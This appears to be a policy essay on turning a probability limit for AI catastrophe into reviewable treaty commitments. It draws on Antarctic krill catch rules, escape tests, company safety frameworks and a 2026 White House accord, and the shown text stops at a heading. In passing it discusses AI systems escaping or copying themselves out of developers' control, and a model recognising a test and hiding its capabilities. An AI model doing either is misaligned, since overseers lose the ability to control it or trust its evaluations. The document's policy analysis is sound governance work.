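Once the analysts know where a policy fails, they can try to make it adaptive. An adaptive plan starts with one action and specifies in advance which observation will make the parties switch to another. Planners call what they monitor a signpost. A city worried about rising seas might build a low wall on foundations wide enough for a high one, measure the sea level every year, and commit to raising the wall once the sea has risen by 20 centimetres. If the sea never rises that far, the city saves the cost of the high wall.

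Suppose the parties to an AI treaty slow down for five years, then stop if inspectors have found an agreed warning sign. Suppose also that the risk and benefits of slowing are spread evenly over the decade, and that the sign appears in exactly those futures where slowing for the full ten years would break the 1% limit. In those futures, the plan carries half the risk of slowing for ten years and still brings 5 units of benefit. It succeeds if the risk from continuing would have been at most 9.9%, about twice the maximum for slowing alone.

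The improvement depends on how reliable the sign is. If it had an even chance of appearing in a dangerous future, the 9.9% would fall to 6.6%. A false alarm would leave the parties 5 units worse off. The sign also has to come early enough to act on, since a city can't start raising its wall once the water is at the top. A state that needs two years to wind down its AI projects needs more than two years' warning. The sceptics, who expect slow change, would probably count on getting that much warning, but the concerned specialists might not.

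### How probabilities come back in

The parties must also decide how to generate the futures and in how many of them a policy has to succeed. The table shows the share of futures in which each policy succeeds, for two ways of spacing the risk of continuing. In the first, the risks are evenly spaced between 0.1% and 25%. In the second, they are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so as many futures have a risk between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%.

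| Policy | Even spacing | Logarithmic spacing |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 4% | 42% |
| Slow down | 19% | 70% |
| Slow down, with a perfect signpost | 39% | 83% |
| Stop | 0% | 0% |

If the parties required success in half of the futures, slowing down would pass with logarithmic spacing and fail with even spacing. If they required 80%, only the plan with the signpost could pass, and only with logarithmic spacing. Sceptics would presumably argue for logarithmic spacing, because it generates more of the futures they consider likely.

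Robust satisficing means choosing the policy that meets your minimum goals across the widest range of futures. The philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad have examined it as a norm for what people ought to choose under deep uncertainty. They discuss the challenge that the norm may seem plausible only because people tacitly assign probabilities to the futures, which deep uncertainty is supposed to rule out. The table illustrates this worry, because counting futures treats them all as equally likely. Whoever chooses the spacing therefore implicitly weights the experts' estimates.

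Defenders can reply that the main result is the threshold, not the count. Slowing down fails when the risk of continuing exceeds 4.9%, whatever the spacing, and both camps can accept that finding. This is a good reply if the analysts only want to inform a debate, but it doesn't produce a decision. The sceptics put the risk at 0.1% and the concerned specialists put it at 25%, so the parties still have to judge whether it is above or below 4.9%.

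The other challenge Mogensen and Thorstad discuss is why anyone should settle for "good enough" instead of looking for the best option, in some sense that accounts for robustness. This is a practical problem for the treaty because its definition of success ignores how badly a policy fails. A policy that met both goals in 85% of futures but led to certain catastrophe in the rest would beat the plan with the signpost, which meets them in at most 83% but never carries a risk above 2.5%. Maximin would rank the plan with the signpost higher. Negotiators who use robust satisficing would therefore need a second condition that limits the damage when a policy fails.

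A minimum standard is easy to review. If the parties agree on the model, the spacing and the required share before the first run, a second team can rerun the simulations and get the same answer. That is a lot to agree on in advance, but one treaty body has done so.

### The simulated rule for Antarctic krill

Krill are small crustaceans that whales, seals and penguins eat. People catch them mostly for dietary supplements, feed for farmed fish, and pet food. The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR), whose members are 26 countries and the European Union, has managed the fishery since 1982. Its founding convention requires members to keep fished stocks productive, preserve the relationships among species, and prevent changes that could not be reversed within two or three decades.

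These principles are too vague to yield a catch limit. *From strategic ambiguity to technical reference points in the Antarctic krill fishery* (Simeon Hill, 2013) suggests that the drafters made them vague on purpose, so that everybody could agree. To apply them, CCAMLR's scientists paired a state of the krill stock with a probability of ending up in it. The resulting rule compares the spawning biomass, the total weight of krill mature enough to reproduce, with the median that scientists would expect without fishing (Hill, Atkinson and colleagues, 2016, *Is current management of the Antarctic krill fishery in the Atlantic sector*; CCAMLR, 2025).

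1. Find the harvest rate at which the spawning biomass has a 10% chance of falling below 20% of its unfished median at some time during 20 years.
2. Find the harvest rate at which the median spawning biomass after 20 years is 75% of its unfished median.
3. Take the lower of the two rates.
4. Multiply it by the estimated weight of the unfished stock to get the yearly catch limit.

The first step sets a numerical limit on the probability of a specified event within a specified period. The second leaves more krill than the stock would need just to replace itself, so that the animals that eat krill have food.

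To find the two rates, a computer runs many simulations of the krill population. For each run, it picks a starting biomass at random from a distribution based on survey data. It also draws values from plausible ranges for other uncertain quantities, such as how many young krill join the stock, then projects the population 20 years ahead under a constant harvest. If the biomass falls below the 20% line in 60 of 1,000 runs, the chance is 6%, and the analysts can raise the harvest until the biomass falls below the line in 100 of the 1,000.

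The two steps respond differently to uncertainty. If scientists widen the range for young krill, more of the runs include a string of bad years, so the first step will usually give a lower rate. The second step uses a median, which may barely change. Greater uncertainty therefore makes the rule stricter only if the first step already sets the rate or begins to set it as the range widens.

In 2000, four ships surveyed about 2 million of the 3.5 million square kilometres in CCAMLR's main krill region, in the south-west Atlantic. Scientists later estimated the krill biomass at 60.3 million tonnes. The rule gave a harvest rate of 9.3%, so in 2010 CCAMLR set the yearly catch limit at 5.61 million tonnes.

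The result depends heavily on the inputs. In 2022, CCAMLR's Scientific Committee endorsed a rate of only 3.38%, based on data on young krill from 12 surveys, for the waters around the Antarctic Peninsula, one of the region's four areas. Applied to the available biomass estimate, that rate gave a limit of 668,101 tonnes for the Peninsula. A rate of 9.3% would have allowed about 1.8 million tonnes. The two rates apply to different areas, so they needn't be equal, but a party that wanted a higher limit could gain a lot by reopening the argument about the inputs.

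A working group also noticed in 2010 that the number of krill varies widely from year to year, and that the chance of falling below the 20% line may exceed 10% even if nobody fishes. The first step, taken literally, would then allow no fishing, and even a complete ban wouldn't satisfy it. A limit on the upper probability of an AI catastrophe can have the same defect. The krill negotiators could fix their rule by limiting how much fishing adds to the risk, and an AI treaty could try to limit how much each party's projects add. But the reviewers would then need two uncertain estimates, one with the projects and one without.

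Trathan, Friedlaender and colleagues write in *The fishery for Antarctic krill* (2025) that nobody has tested these harvest rules empirically. Catches have stayed far below 5.61 million tonnes, so CCAMLR has not observed the effects of fishing at that level.

### Simulating where the fleets should fish

The rule treats the region as a single stock. If the fleets took their whole catch near a few penguin colonies, those penguins could go hungry while the total stock stayed healthy. Scientists therefore built a second model, with 34 groups of fish, penguins, seals and whales spread over 15 small areas, and compared three ways of dividing the catch among the areas. Simeon Hill reanalysed the model's results.

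This second exercise looks much more like robust decision-making. The modellers didn't know whether krill drift from one area to another, or how strongly a shortage of krill reduces the number of young that predators raise. They picked two contrasting hypotheses for each question, making four scenarios, and ran each scenario 1,001 times with different random variation from year to year. Each run had 20 years of fishing followed by 20 years without any.

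Of the three options, dividing the catch according to where the fleets had fished in the past was the riskiest for predators, and dividing it according to how much krill the predators in each area need was the safest. The modellers had counted a population as depleted if it was below 75% of its size without fishing. Hill tried thresholds from 10% to 100% to see whether the ranking depended on this definition. The estimated probability of depletion changed with the threshold, and averaging over many groups of animals made the highest risks look smaller. But the ranking mostly stayed the same, except under extreme thresholds or when he averaged over large groups.

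So the simulations were better at comparing policies than at measuring the risk of any one of them. The measured risk also depended on pooling all 4,004 runs, which gives each of the four scenarios a weight of one quarter. Governments could use a ranking like this one to choose between two AI policies, but not to check whether they had kept a promise to hold the probability of catastrophe below 1%.

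### The limit that actually binds

The 5.61 million tonnes have never constrained anyone, because a much lower number applies first. In 1991, when the yearly limit was 1.5 million tonnes, CCAMLR agreed that it would set limits for smaller areas if the catch in the main fishing areas ever exceeded 620,000 tonnes. The members got this figure by adding up the largest catch that fleets had ever taken in each of the region's four areas. These record catches came from different seasons:

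| Area | Largest catch before 1991, in tonnes | Season |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Peninsula | 105,554 | 1988/89 |
| South Orkney Islands | 257,695 | 1981/82 |
| South Georgia | 256,206 | 1986/87 |
| South Sandwich Islands | 10 | 1982/83 |
| Total | 619,465 | |

In 2007 the members made the figure an interim cap, though CCAMLR calls it the "trigger level". The fleets may not catch more than 620,000 tonnes a year until CCAMLR has divided the full limit among smaller areas, which it has still not done.

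The simulated limit rose to 4 million tonnes in 2000, fell to 3.47 million in 2007 and rose again in 2010, as scientists got new data and improved their models. The 620,000-tonne cap stayed the same. Corrected records now put the sum of the historic catches at 676,303 tonnes, and CCAMLR hasn't adjusted the cap for that either. Trathan and colleagues write that the cap has "little scientific basis" in any assessment of the stock.

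The cap may still have been safe for the stock as a whole, since it is about 1% of the biomass estimated in 2000. Hill and colleagues made deliberately low estimates of the biomass in later years from local surveys, and found that fishing at the cap would take less than 7% of it a year on average, below the 9.3% that the rule allowed. But the members had agreed on a cap that nobody derived from an acceptable level of risk, and they found it easier to keep than the limit their scientists had simulated.

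### The lapse in 2024

A cap on the total doesn't stop the fleets from crowding into one place. In 2009 CCAMLR also limited how much of the 620,000 tonnes could come from each area, to 25% from the Peninsula, 45% each from the South Orkneys and South Georgia, and 15% from the South Sandwich Islands. These shares add up to 130%, so the fleets had some choice of where to fish within the total cap.

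The measure had an expiry date, and CCAMLR could extend it only by consensus. Members did so in 2021, 2022 and 2023, by one year each time, but not in 2024, and the measure lapsed. Australia and the United States later blamed a single member, according to CCAMLR's report of its 2025 meeting.

In the next season, the fleets took 359,266 tonnes from around the Peninsula, more than twice the previous year's catch and 2.3 times what the lapsed measure would have allowed. The catch for the whole region reached the cap for the first time, and CCAMLR closed the fishery in August 2025, almost four months before the season was due to end (Associated Press, *Antarctica's krill fishery shut down after record catch triggers early closure*).

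Voluntary promises did not replace the lapsed measure. At the 2025 meeting, some members recalled that ARK, an association of krill-fishing companies, had promised to spread its catch as the measure had required but had not done so. Chile reported that its industry had left the Peninsula when the catch there reached the old limit.

The Scientific Committee advised that the cap alone was "not precautionary", because the catch was so concentrated, and that members urgently needed to spread it out. Most members agreed. China replied that fishing fleets naturally gather where the krill are, that this had done no ecological harm around the Peninsula, and that every vessel had complied with the cap. Russia pointed to the 5.61 million tonnes as evidence that the cap was cautious. But the American delegation reminded the meeting that scientists had calculated that larger figure on the understanding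 that CCAMLR would divide it among smaller areas. Members did not approve Norway's proposal for a new system with a limit of nearly 1.2 million tonnes, according to Mongabay's *Antarctic conservation summit closes with stalemate on MPAs, krill fishing rules* (2025). They also couldn't agree to bring back the old measure for a year.

*The krill crisis* (Walters, 2026) reports that the catch reached the cap again on 12 August 2026, and the fishery closed early for the second year running. The 2026 meeting ended on 30 October without new rules (Heilprin, 2026, *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute*), and members agreed on no new measures for krill (Heath, 2026, *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*). A campaign group's release, *The Tide Is Turning* (Eco News, 2026), says that key members will hold further talks so that CCAMLR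 can adopt a revised system in 2027.

Because decisions required consensus, one objection is enough to keep the cap, which has no expiry date, but was also enough to end the shares for each area, which needed regular renewal. Negotiators of an AI treaty would do well to ask which rules would remain in force if future talks failed.

### Why it helps to count catches

The catch limit passes all four checks for a reviewable commitment. Vessels report their catches for every five-day period within two days of its end, and since the 2021 season CCAMLR has aimed to have scientific observers cover the whole krill fleet. Anyone with the reports can add them up. In 2025 the total exceeded the cap by 4,917 tonnes, and the members' own report records the excess. Catches are counted repeatedly throughout the season, and the fleets can change the result by stopping. According to CCAMLR's *Fishery Report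 2025* (2026), the fleets caught about 101,000 tonnes that July, so the excess was roughly a day and a half of fishing at that rate.

The simulated rule behind the 5.61 million tonne catch limit does less well. Another team could reproduce the calculation, since the current version of the model is public. New data could reveal a breach, meaning that the permitted harvest carried more than a 10% chance of crossing the 20% line, and fishing less would normally lower that chance. But CCAMLR has no fixed schedule for repeating the assessment, and the limit still depends on a survey from 2000. A single survey may be a poor guide to the usual size of the stock, because in local surveys krill biomass was below a quarter of its long-term average in 2 of 16 years around South Georgia and in 3 of 16 around the Peninsula.

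In principle, CCAMLR would use a probability only when it sets the limit, and would count tonnes caught from then on. A member could dispute the model when the limit came up for revision, but it couldn't justify exceeding the limit by arguing that its tonnes were less dangerous than other members'. COSPAR's limit on bacterial spores has the same advantage.

CCAMLR could also let the shares add up to 130% because it counted the total catch and could halt everyone when it reached 620,000 tonnes. Nobody could watch the total probability of an AI catastrophe rise towards 1% and then call a halt, so the shares in an AI budget would have to add up to no more than the limit.

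The krill cap is shared by all the fleets, with no national quotas, and that feature would be dangerous to copy. In 2025 Norwegian vessels took 52% of the catch and Chinese vessels 37%. When the catch nears a shared limit, each fleet has a reason to fish quickly, before the others use up what remains. An AI treaty that set a shared ceiling on something countable, such as the computing power used to train new models, could similarly reward the countries that trained fastest.

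### A registry of planned responses to AI scenarios

Mengesha would apply robust decision-making to AI without first getting governments and companies to agree on probabilities. They may never agree on how likely a disaster is, but they can still disclose what they would do if one threatened. AI companies already publish policies that commit them to extra safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of capability. Mengesha thinks these policies work reasonably well inside one company but leave gaps between companies and between types of danger. For example, a model might copy itself out of its developer's control but then fail to improve itself further, and current policies include no agreed response to that.

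The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry:

1. An independent panel with rotating members writes a library of scenarios.
2. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies each file a plan for every relevant scenario. The plan states what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they have set aside for it.
3. A public authority compares the plans and looks for gaps, overlaps and conflicts.
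4. Drills and real incidents show where the scenarios need changing.

A good plan could earn a company lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. A company might also post a bond and lose it if it failed to act when the conditions it had set were met.

Experiments on climate cooperation give one reason to think published plans could help. In these games, players pay into a common fund to avoid a catastrophe that strikes if they contribute too little. Mengesha reports that when players don't know where the threshold lies, their contributions collapse, even if they understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. Each player expects the others to hold back. A limit on the probability of AI catastrophe would put states in a similar position, because they don't know how much restraint would keep the risk under the limit. Publishing plans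 wouldn't remove that uncertainty, but it would make it easier for each state to predict what the others will do.

The registry passes some of the checks for a commitment. If a company files a plan to shut down a model within a day of discovering that the model has copied itself, a reviewer can find out whether the company did so. But the company writes its own plan, and a vague or undemanding one is easy to follow. Mengesha expects companies to resist precise conditions, because ambiguity helps them bargain with regulators and competitors. Precise conditions can also be wrong, leading to false alarms that would build pressure to relax the plans, or to missed warnings that would let harm accumulate. And since the authority might keep the filed plans confidential, outsiders couldn't always tell whether a company had followed its own. Mengesha claims only that the registry would be better than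 having the first conversation during the crisis.

The registry also wouldn't show whether the probability of catastrophe is below 1%. It collects responses to scenarios without simulating how they would work together, so it provides only some of the inputs for robust decision-making.

### What an AI simulation would need

Analysts can simulate AI policy today if they use the simulation to explore what follows from different assumptions rather than to predict what will happen. The small signpost example is a simulation of this kind. In it, the reliability of the warning sign greatly affects the result, whichever experts are right about the risk. A fuller model might include how fast capabilities grow, how soon rivals copy a breakthrough, how often safeguards fail and how long governments take to react. A policy that failed in nearly every simulated future would be a poor candidate for a treaty,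 even if nobody could say how likely each future was.

To set a limit as CCAMLR does, the parties would also need an agreed model of how something they control affects the probability of catastrophe. In the krill model, people control the catch and want to protect the spawning biomass, and everybody understands how fishing reduces that biomass. Governments can control the computing power used to train AI models, but no agreed equation connects computing power with the probability of catastrophe. The sceptics and the concerned specialists disagree largely about what that equation would look like. If the analysts included both views, the simulation would produce a range about as wide as the one the panel started with.

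The input ranges would also be harder to defend. Krill scientists could use 12 surveys to estimate how the number of young krill varies. AI researchers can measure how quickly training runs have grown, but they have no comparable data on how governments respond to a system that has escaped control.

A model of AI would also have to include people who react to the rules. In the krill simulations, the analysts could set a harvest and let the population respond, since krill don't respond strategically to rules. A treaty that slowed AI development in some countries might lead others to speed up or companies to move their work abroad, and the size of that reaction could determine whether the treaty made the world safer.

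Finally, the modellers would need some history to check their model against. Before using the model of predators, scientists adjusted it until its simulation of 1970 to 2006 matched what they believed had happened, with fewer krill and penguins and more whales and seals. An AI model could reproduce the growth of computing power and perhaps the number of minor incidents. But models that imply a 0.1% risk of catastrophe per decade and models that imply 25% could both fit that record, because under either, a catastrophe by now would have been unlikely.

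## Replacing the probability with observable triggers

CCAMLR uses a probability to set its krill limit and then counts tonnes, and COSPAR replaced its contamination quota with categories of mission. The parties to an AI treaty could also keep their probability limit but bind themselves to triggers instead. A trigger is an observable condition that obliges a party to take an action fixed in advance, like the signposts in an adaptive plan. For example, if an AI model gets past its developer's monitoring in an agreed test, the developer must stop using the model until it has fixed the weakness. The developer breaches the treaty if it keeps using the model before then, not by crossing the trigger. A reviewer can check both the test result and the developer's response without estimating the probability of catastrophe.

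### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, explain how a limit on risk and a rule about something observable could work together. They compare three quantities that a rule might use:

- A compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train a model. Developers can forecast it before training starts, but it is a poor guide to danger. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations to pick out models that need closer scrutiny.
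- A capability threshold is something a model can do, such as giving useful instructions for making a biological weapon. Developers can test for it, though the danger also depends on how many people want such a weapon and how well prepared society is.
- A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. A probability limit is a risk threshold.

Koessler and colleagues think that risk thresholds would be the best basis for decisions if risk estimates were good enough. A company that looks only at capabilities may guard against a harmless capability, or unintentionally treat cyberattacks much more strictly than biological weapons. Setting the acceptable risk in advance also prevents a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But AI risk estimates are still unreliable, partly because the relevant information is split between companies,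 which know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence about potential attackers.

They therefore recommend using the risk threshold mainly to set capability thresholds:

1. A regulator, or failing that a company, decides how much risk is acceptable.
2. Analysts trace the ways in which a model's capabilities could lead to harm.
3. They estimate the level of capability at which the risk would become unacceptable, and the safeguards that would bring it back down.
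4. Developers test their models for that level of capability and add the safeguards when a model reaches it.

Koessler and colleagues want the uncertain estimates to "inform", not "determine", the capability threshold at the third step. A company could keep a threshold that the estimates suggest is too loose if the capability is very beneficial or the company has good reason to distrust the estimates. Companies could also compare a risk estimate directly with the risk threshold, but if the estimate is over the threshold, they might only have to notify the board or a regulator, or run more tests.

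This is sensible advice for a company whose risk estimates are unreliable. But if the company may overrule those estimates, outsiders cannot use the risk threshold to show that it has broken a promise. In a treaty that followed this advice, only the capability threshold could be binding.

Using the estimates only to set capability thresholds also doesn't remove the temptation to make them low, since a low estimate justifies a looser threshold. Koessler and colleagues suggest having a different group of assessors estimate each step towards a harm. One group might estimate how much a model helps people acquire a biological agent, and another how much it helps them release it. An assessor who wanted a particular overall estimate would then control only part of it.

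Later work has developed the second and third steps. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a method that researchers have applied to nine models of cyber risk. The researchers choose representative attacks, split each one into steps, estimate how each step would go without AI, and use an AI model's test scores to estimate how much the AI changes each step.

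Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, give the risk threshold a firmer role. They think a company should publish the probability and severity of harm it will accept, show that its capability thresholds and safeguards keep the risk below that level, and pause if it can't make the safeguards good enough. One reason they give is that outsiders can see when a company loosens a published limit.

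### From a probability to a test

To turn the hypothetical limit of 1% per decade into a trigger, suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, and the panel gives a range for the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds a system that could escape human control | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Such a system escapes | 0.01 | 0.3 |
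| The escape leads to a catastrophe | 0.01 | 0.5 |

The probability of catastrophe by this route is the product of the three:

lowest: 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

highest: 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.075, or 7.5%

No single factor varies by more than 50-fold, but the product varies by 7,500-fold. The parties have to reduce the upper end by a factor of 7.5 to bring it under the limit.

They could do this with a trigger that lowers the second factor. Before using a new system, a developer must run an agreed test that gives it opportunities to escape. If it takes one, the developer may not use it until it passes. Let d be the share of dangerous systems that the test catches, and assume that developers make every system they catch safe. The upper end is then

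0.5 × 0.3 × (1 − d) × 0.5 = 7.5% × (1 − d)

A test that catches half of the dangerous systems lowers the upper end to 3.75%, and one that catches 90% lowers it to 0.75%. Meeting the limit requires a test that catches at least 87%. Researchers could estimate d by running the test on systems they had deliberately trained to escape, but systems that became dangerous by accident might behave differently.

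The figure of 87% depends on the other two factors, which the test doesn't measure. The calculation used the highest estimate for both, but the drafters could have made other choices.

| Values assumed for the first and third factors | Highest acceptable probability of escape | Share of dangerous systems the test must catch |
|---|---|---|
| Highest (0.5 and 0.5) | 4% | 87% |
| Midpoints (0.3 and 0.255) | 13% | 56% |
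| Lowest (0.1 and 0.01) | Any | None |

A state could propose the 56% test as a purely technical standard. If the other two factors were both at the top of their ranges, the upper end would still be 3.3%, and nobody could tell this from the rule. The third factor matters most. Anyone who puts it at 1% will think the parties need no trigger, because even with the highest values for the other two the product is only 0.15%. The sceptics and the concerned specialists would then continue their disagreement as an argument about how good the test has to be. The parties could make the assumption visible by publishing the values they used for the other two factors alongside the trigger.

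The parties could also reduce a different factor. A halt to training runs above a certain size would lower the first, and an emergency system for shutting down data centres would lower the third. Either measure would have to reduce its factor from 50% to 6.7%. The halt would give up some of the benefits of AI, while the emergency system might not work the first time anyone needed it. The parties would have to weigh those drawbacks, because the 1% limit doesn't specify which of the three factors to reduce.

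### The European code of practice

Companies that sign the code of practice for the EU's AI Act have to judge risks against acceptance criteria and leave a safety margin. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the margin should allow for the possibility that a model becomes more capable after its assessment, that testers missed some of what it can do, or that users find ways around its safeguards.

In the worked example, the parties could create a margin by requiring a test that catches 95% of dangerous systems instead of 87%. The upper end would fall to 0.375%, so the true figure could be 2.6 times higher than that without exceeding the limit. Koessler and colleagues think the margin should be larger for harms that are more serious and harder to reverse. Dutch nuclear rules follow a similar principle, with a probability limit for accidents that kill 100 people that is a hundredth of the limit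 for those that kill ten.

If a risk is unacceptable, a company has to add safeguards, hold back the model or withdraw it. If it goes ahead, it has to give its reasons in a report. A company can meet these obligations without naming a probability. The code allows risk estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", as well as ranges of probability and of damage in euros. A reviewer could check that a company had applied its criteria, but couldn't add up several companies' "moderate" risks and compare the total with 1%.

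### What the companies have promised

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate safeguards. Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks that 12 companies had published by 2025, using 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

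None of the 12 companies combined a probability with a severity to state how much risk it would accept. Some specified a severity without a probability. xAI's threshold for misuse was more than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. All 12 scored below 25% for defining their risk tolerance, and none described how it had chosen one. Google DeepMind set no acceptance criteria for misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, because it considered its thresholds for that risk exploratory.

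The capability thresholds were also hard to compare. Jackson and colleagues collected the ones for cyberattacks, mostly from 2025:

| Company | What a model must do to cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| OpenAI ("High" level) | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit useful vulnerabilities automatically |
| Amazon | Enable a moderately skilled person to discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks that use them |
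| Magic | Cut an expert attacker's cost of finding unknown vulnerabilities at least tenfold, among other conditions |
| Google | Provide "sufficient uplift" to high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale |

An evaluator could at least roughly measure a tenfold fall in cost, but two evaluators could easily disagree about what uplift is "sufficient". The same model might also cross Amazon's threshold but not Magic's. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged cyber risk without specifying a threshold for it.

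Numerical standards for safeguards were even rarer. No company scored above 10% for these, and none promised, for example, that fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass its safeguards would succeed. The worked example relies on such a standard because the parties need to know what share of dangerous systems gets through.

The scores are limited evidence because Stelling and colleagues assessed written promises rather than what companies do, and the 2025 frameworks don't show what companies promise now. Their benchmark also came partly from earlier work by members of the same group, SaferAI, which had helped G42, one of the companies assessed, write its framework. But a company that adopted the best existing promise on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have been much more specific by using promises that others had already made.

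Vagueness can also protect a company legally. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, and they face fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. It is still unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises to pause "as appropriate" is much harder to fine than one that promises to pause when a model fails a named test, so the law may discourage the precise triggers that a reviewer needs.

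### Risk compared with what

Many developers consider marginal risk, the risk a new model adds to some baseline. This makes sense for a single release, because withholding a model protects hardly anybody if criminals can already get the same help from another company's model. But Ziosi and colleagues found that developers use different baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models.

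Total risk can rise unnoticed when the baseline moves with the industry. Suppose a rule lets each new model raise the risk per decade by up to 0.1 percentage points above that of the most dangerous model already in use. After 15 releases, the risk could have risen by 1.5 points, more than the invented limit, even though every developer had complied. Ziosi and colleagues compare this to the frog in slowly heated water.

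A company can also loosen its triggers directly after comparing itself with competitors, and the 2025 frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic both allowed this. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its own requirements if another developer released a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, because its own addition to the risk "would be small". Koessler and colleagues had warned that if companies count the systems they expect from competitors when judging their own added risk, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

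A treaty could avoid the moving baseline by measuring every model against the world on the day the parties signed. But the comparison would become more speculative each year, since analysts would have to estimate how dangerous the world would now be if AI had stopped advancing on that day.

### The White House accord

The most prominent new commitments of late 2026 concern procedures rather than levels of risk. On 29 September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump told reporters that the companies "understand that they have to self-police" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Read the deal*). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly drafted the text, and Microsoft and Amazon attended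 the meeting but didn't sign (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

The accord had no dates at first. On 3 December the White House announced five, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| What each company should have | By |
|---|---|
| Its own team watching over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
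| A contract with an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| A published schedule for introducing technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Minimum company standards for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| A first compliance review by independent board members (an aim only) | End of January 2027 |

Anyone will be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor by the end of December, as long as the company names the firm. The accord also addresses a weakness, since seven of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero for involving internal auditors.

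But a company could meet all five deadlines while its models became more dangerous. None of the deadlines refers to a capability or a level of risk, and the standards due in January are the companies' own. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies promised only to "aim" to hold the board meeting, and a company that missed any of the deadlines would break a voluntary promise.

The accord could still form the basis for a trigger. The controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This is close to the second factor in the worked example. If the companies agreed on what counts as unexpected access, let auditors run the tests, and committed in advance to withdraw any model that failed, outsiders could check whether they kept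 that commitment.

### What triggers leave out

A trigger with a fixed test can pass all four checks for a reviewable commitment. A second team can repeat the test, a model can fail it, the treaty can require it before every release, and the developer can change the result by changing the model. Koessler and colleagues consider the results of such tests significantly less uncertain than risk estimates. The main technical worry is that a model might recognise the test and hide what it can do. Every team that repeated the test would then get the same wrong result, and the trigger would appear to be working.

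Triggers also cover only the routes to catastrophe that somebody has foreseen. The escape test, for example, doesn't cover people using an obedient model to make a weapon, so that route needs its own factors and its own test. The companies were especially weak at looking for unforeseen routes. All 12 scored 10% or less on having a process for discovering new kinds of risk.

A compute threshold could help because it applies however a model might cause a catastrophe. It would catch many harmless models and miss dangerous small ones, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter. A treaty could follow their approach, using compute to decide which models need testing and capabilities to decide what must happen next. Evaluators could then at least examine large models for dangers that no one had listed.

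Whoever writes a trigger can also change it. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had weakened some commitments or made them less specific when revising their frameworks, without clearly explaining why. An outsider who sees only the new version can't tell whether a company has learned something or just wants a commitment that is easier to meet. In aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, so a manufacturer can't relax it when a new aircraft falls short. States that write a treaty have no regulator above them, but they could require the other parties' consent for any change. That would make triggers harder to weaken, but also harder to tighten if they turned out to be too lax.

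The last problem is that triggers can't be added up into a total risk. American rocket launches used to have three separate risk limits of 30 in a million each, for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. In 2016 the regulator replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million, close to the sum of the three. It could do this because all three limits used the same unit. Passes on a cyberattack test and an escape test have no common unit. Ziosi and colleagues report that companies mostly judge each risk separately. It is often unclear whether even one unacceptable risk makes a whole model unacceptable.

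Suppose the parties identify three routes to catastrophe and, for each one, set a trigger that keeps the upper end of that route's probability range at 1%. The total could then be as high as 3%. To keep the total at 1%, they could give each route a third of the limit, but the escape test would then have to catch 96% of dangerous systems instead of 87%. If somebody discovered a fourth route, every share would have to shrink. A panel member who put the total risk at 25% could agree that every state had obeyed every trigger and still believe the limit had been broken, and the test results alone could not prove that member wrong.

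## Reviewing the commitment as evidence arrives

Test results, incidents and research will keep arriving after the parties sign. If they have kept a probability limit, or used one to set their triggers, they will have to revise the panel's estimates at every review. Two mathematical results complicate this. With some credal sets, the range of probabilities stays the same however much evidence comes in, and some tests widen the panel's range whatever their outcome.

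### How a credal set changes with evidence

The standard method is to update each member of the set separately by Bayes' rule. Let p be the probability that one member gives to a catastrophe. Let a be the probability it gives to the new evidence if a catastrophe is coming, and b the probability if none is coming. The member's new probability of catastrophe is

a × p / (a × p + b × (1 − p))

The new lower and upper probabilities are the smallest and largest of these results.

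Suppose AI systems pass a demanding safety test, and the panel agrees that a pass is 33 times as likely if no catastrophe is coming as it is if one is. A member who had put the probability of catastrophe at 25% would lower it to 1%, and a member who had put it at 0.1% would lower it to 0.003%. The whole range would then meet the hypothetical limit of 1% per decade. So a panel can learn from evidence even if its members' initial estimates differ widely, as long as they agree on what the evidence means.

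### Inertia

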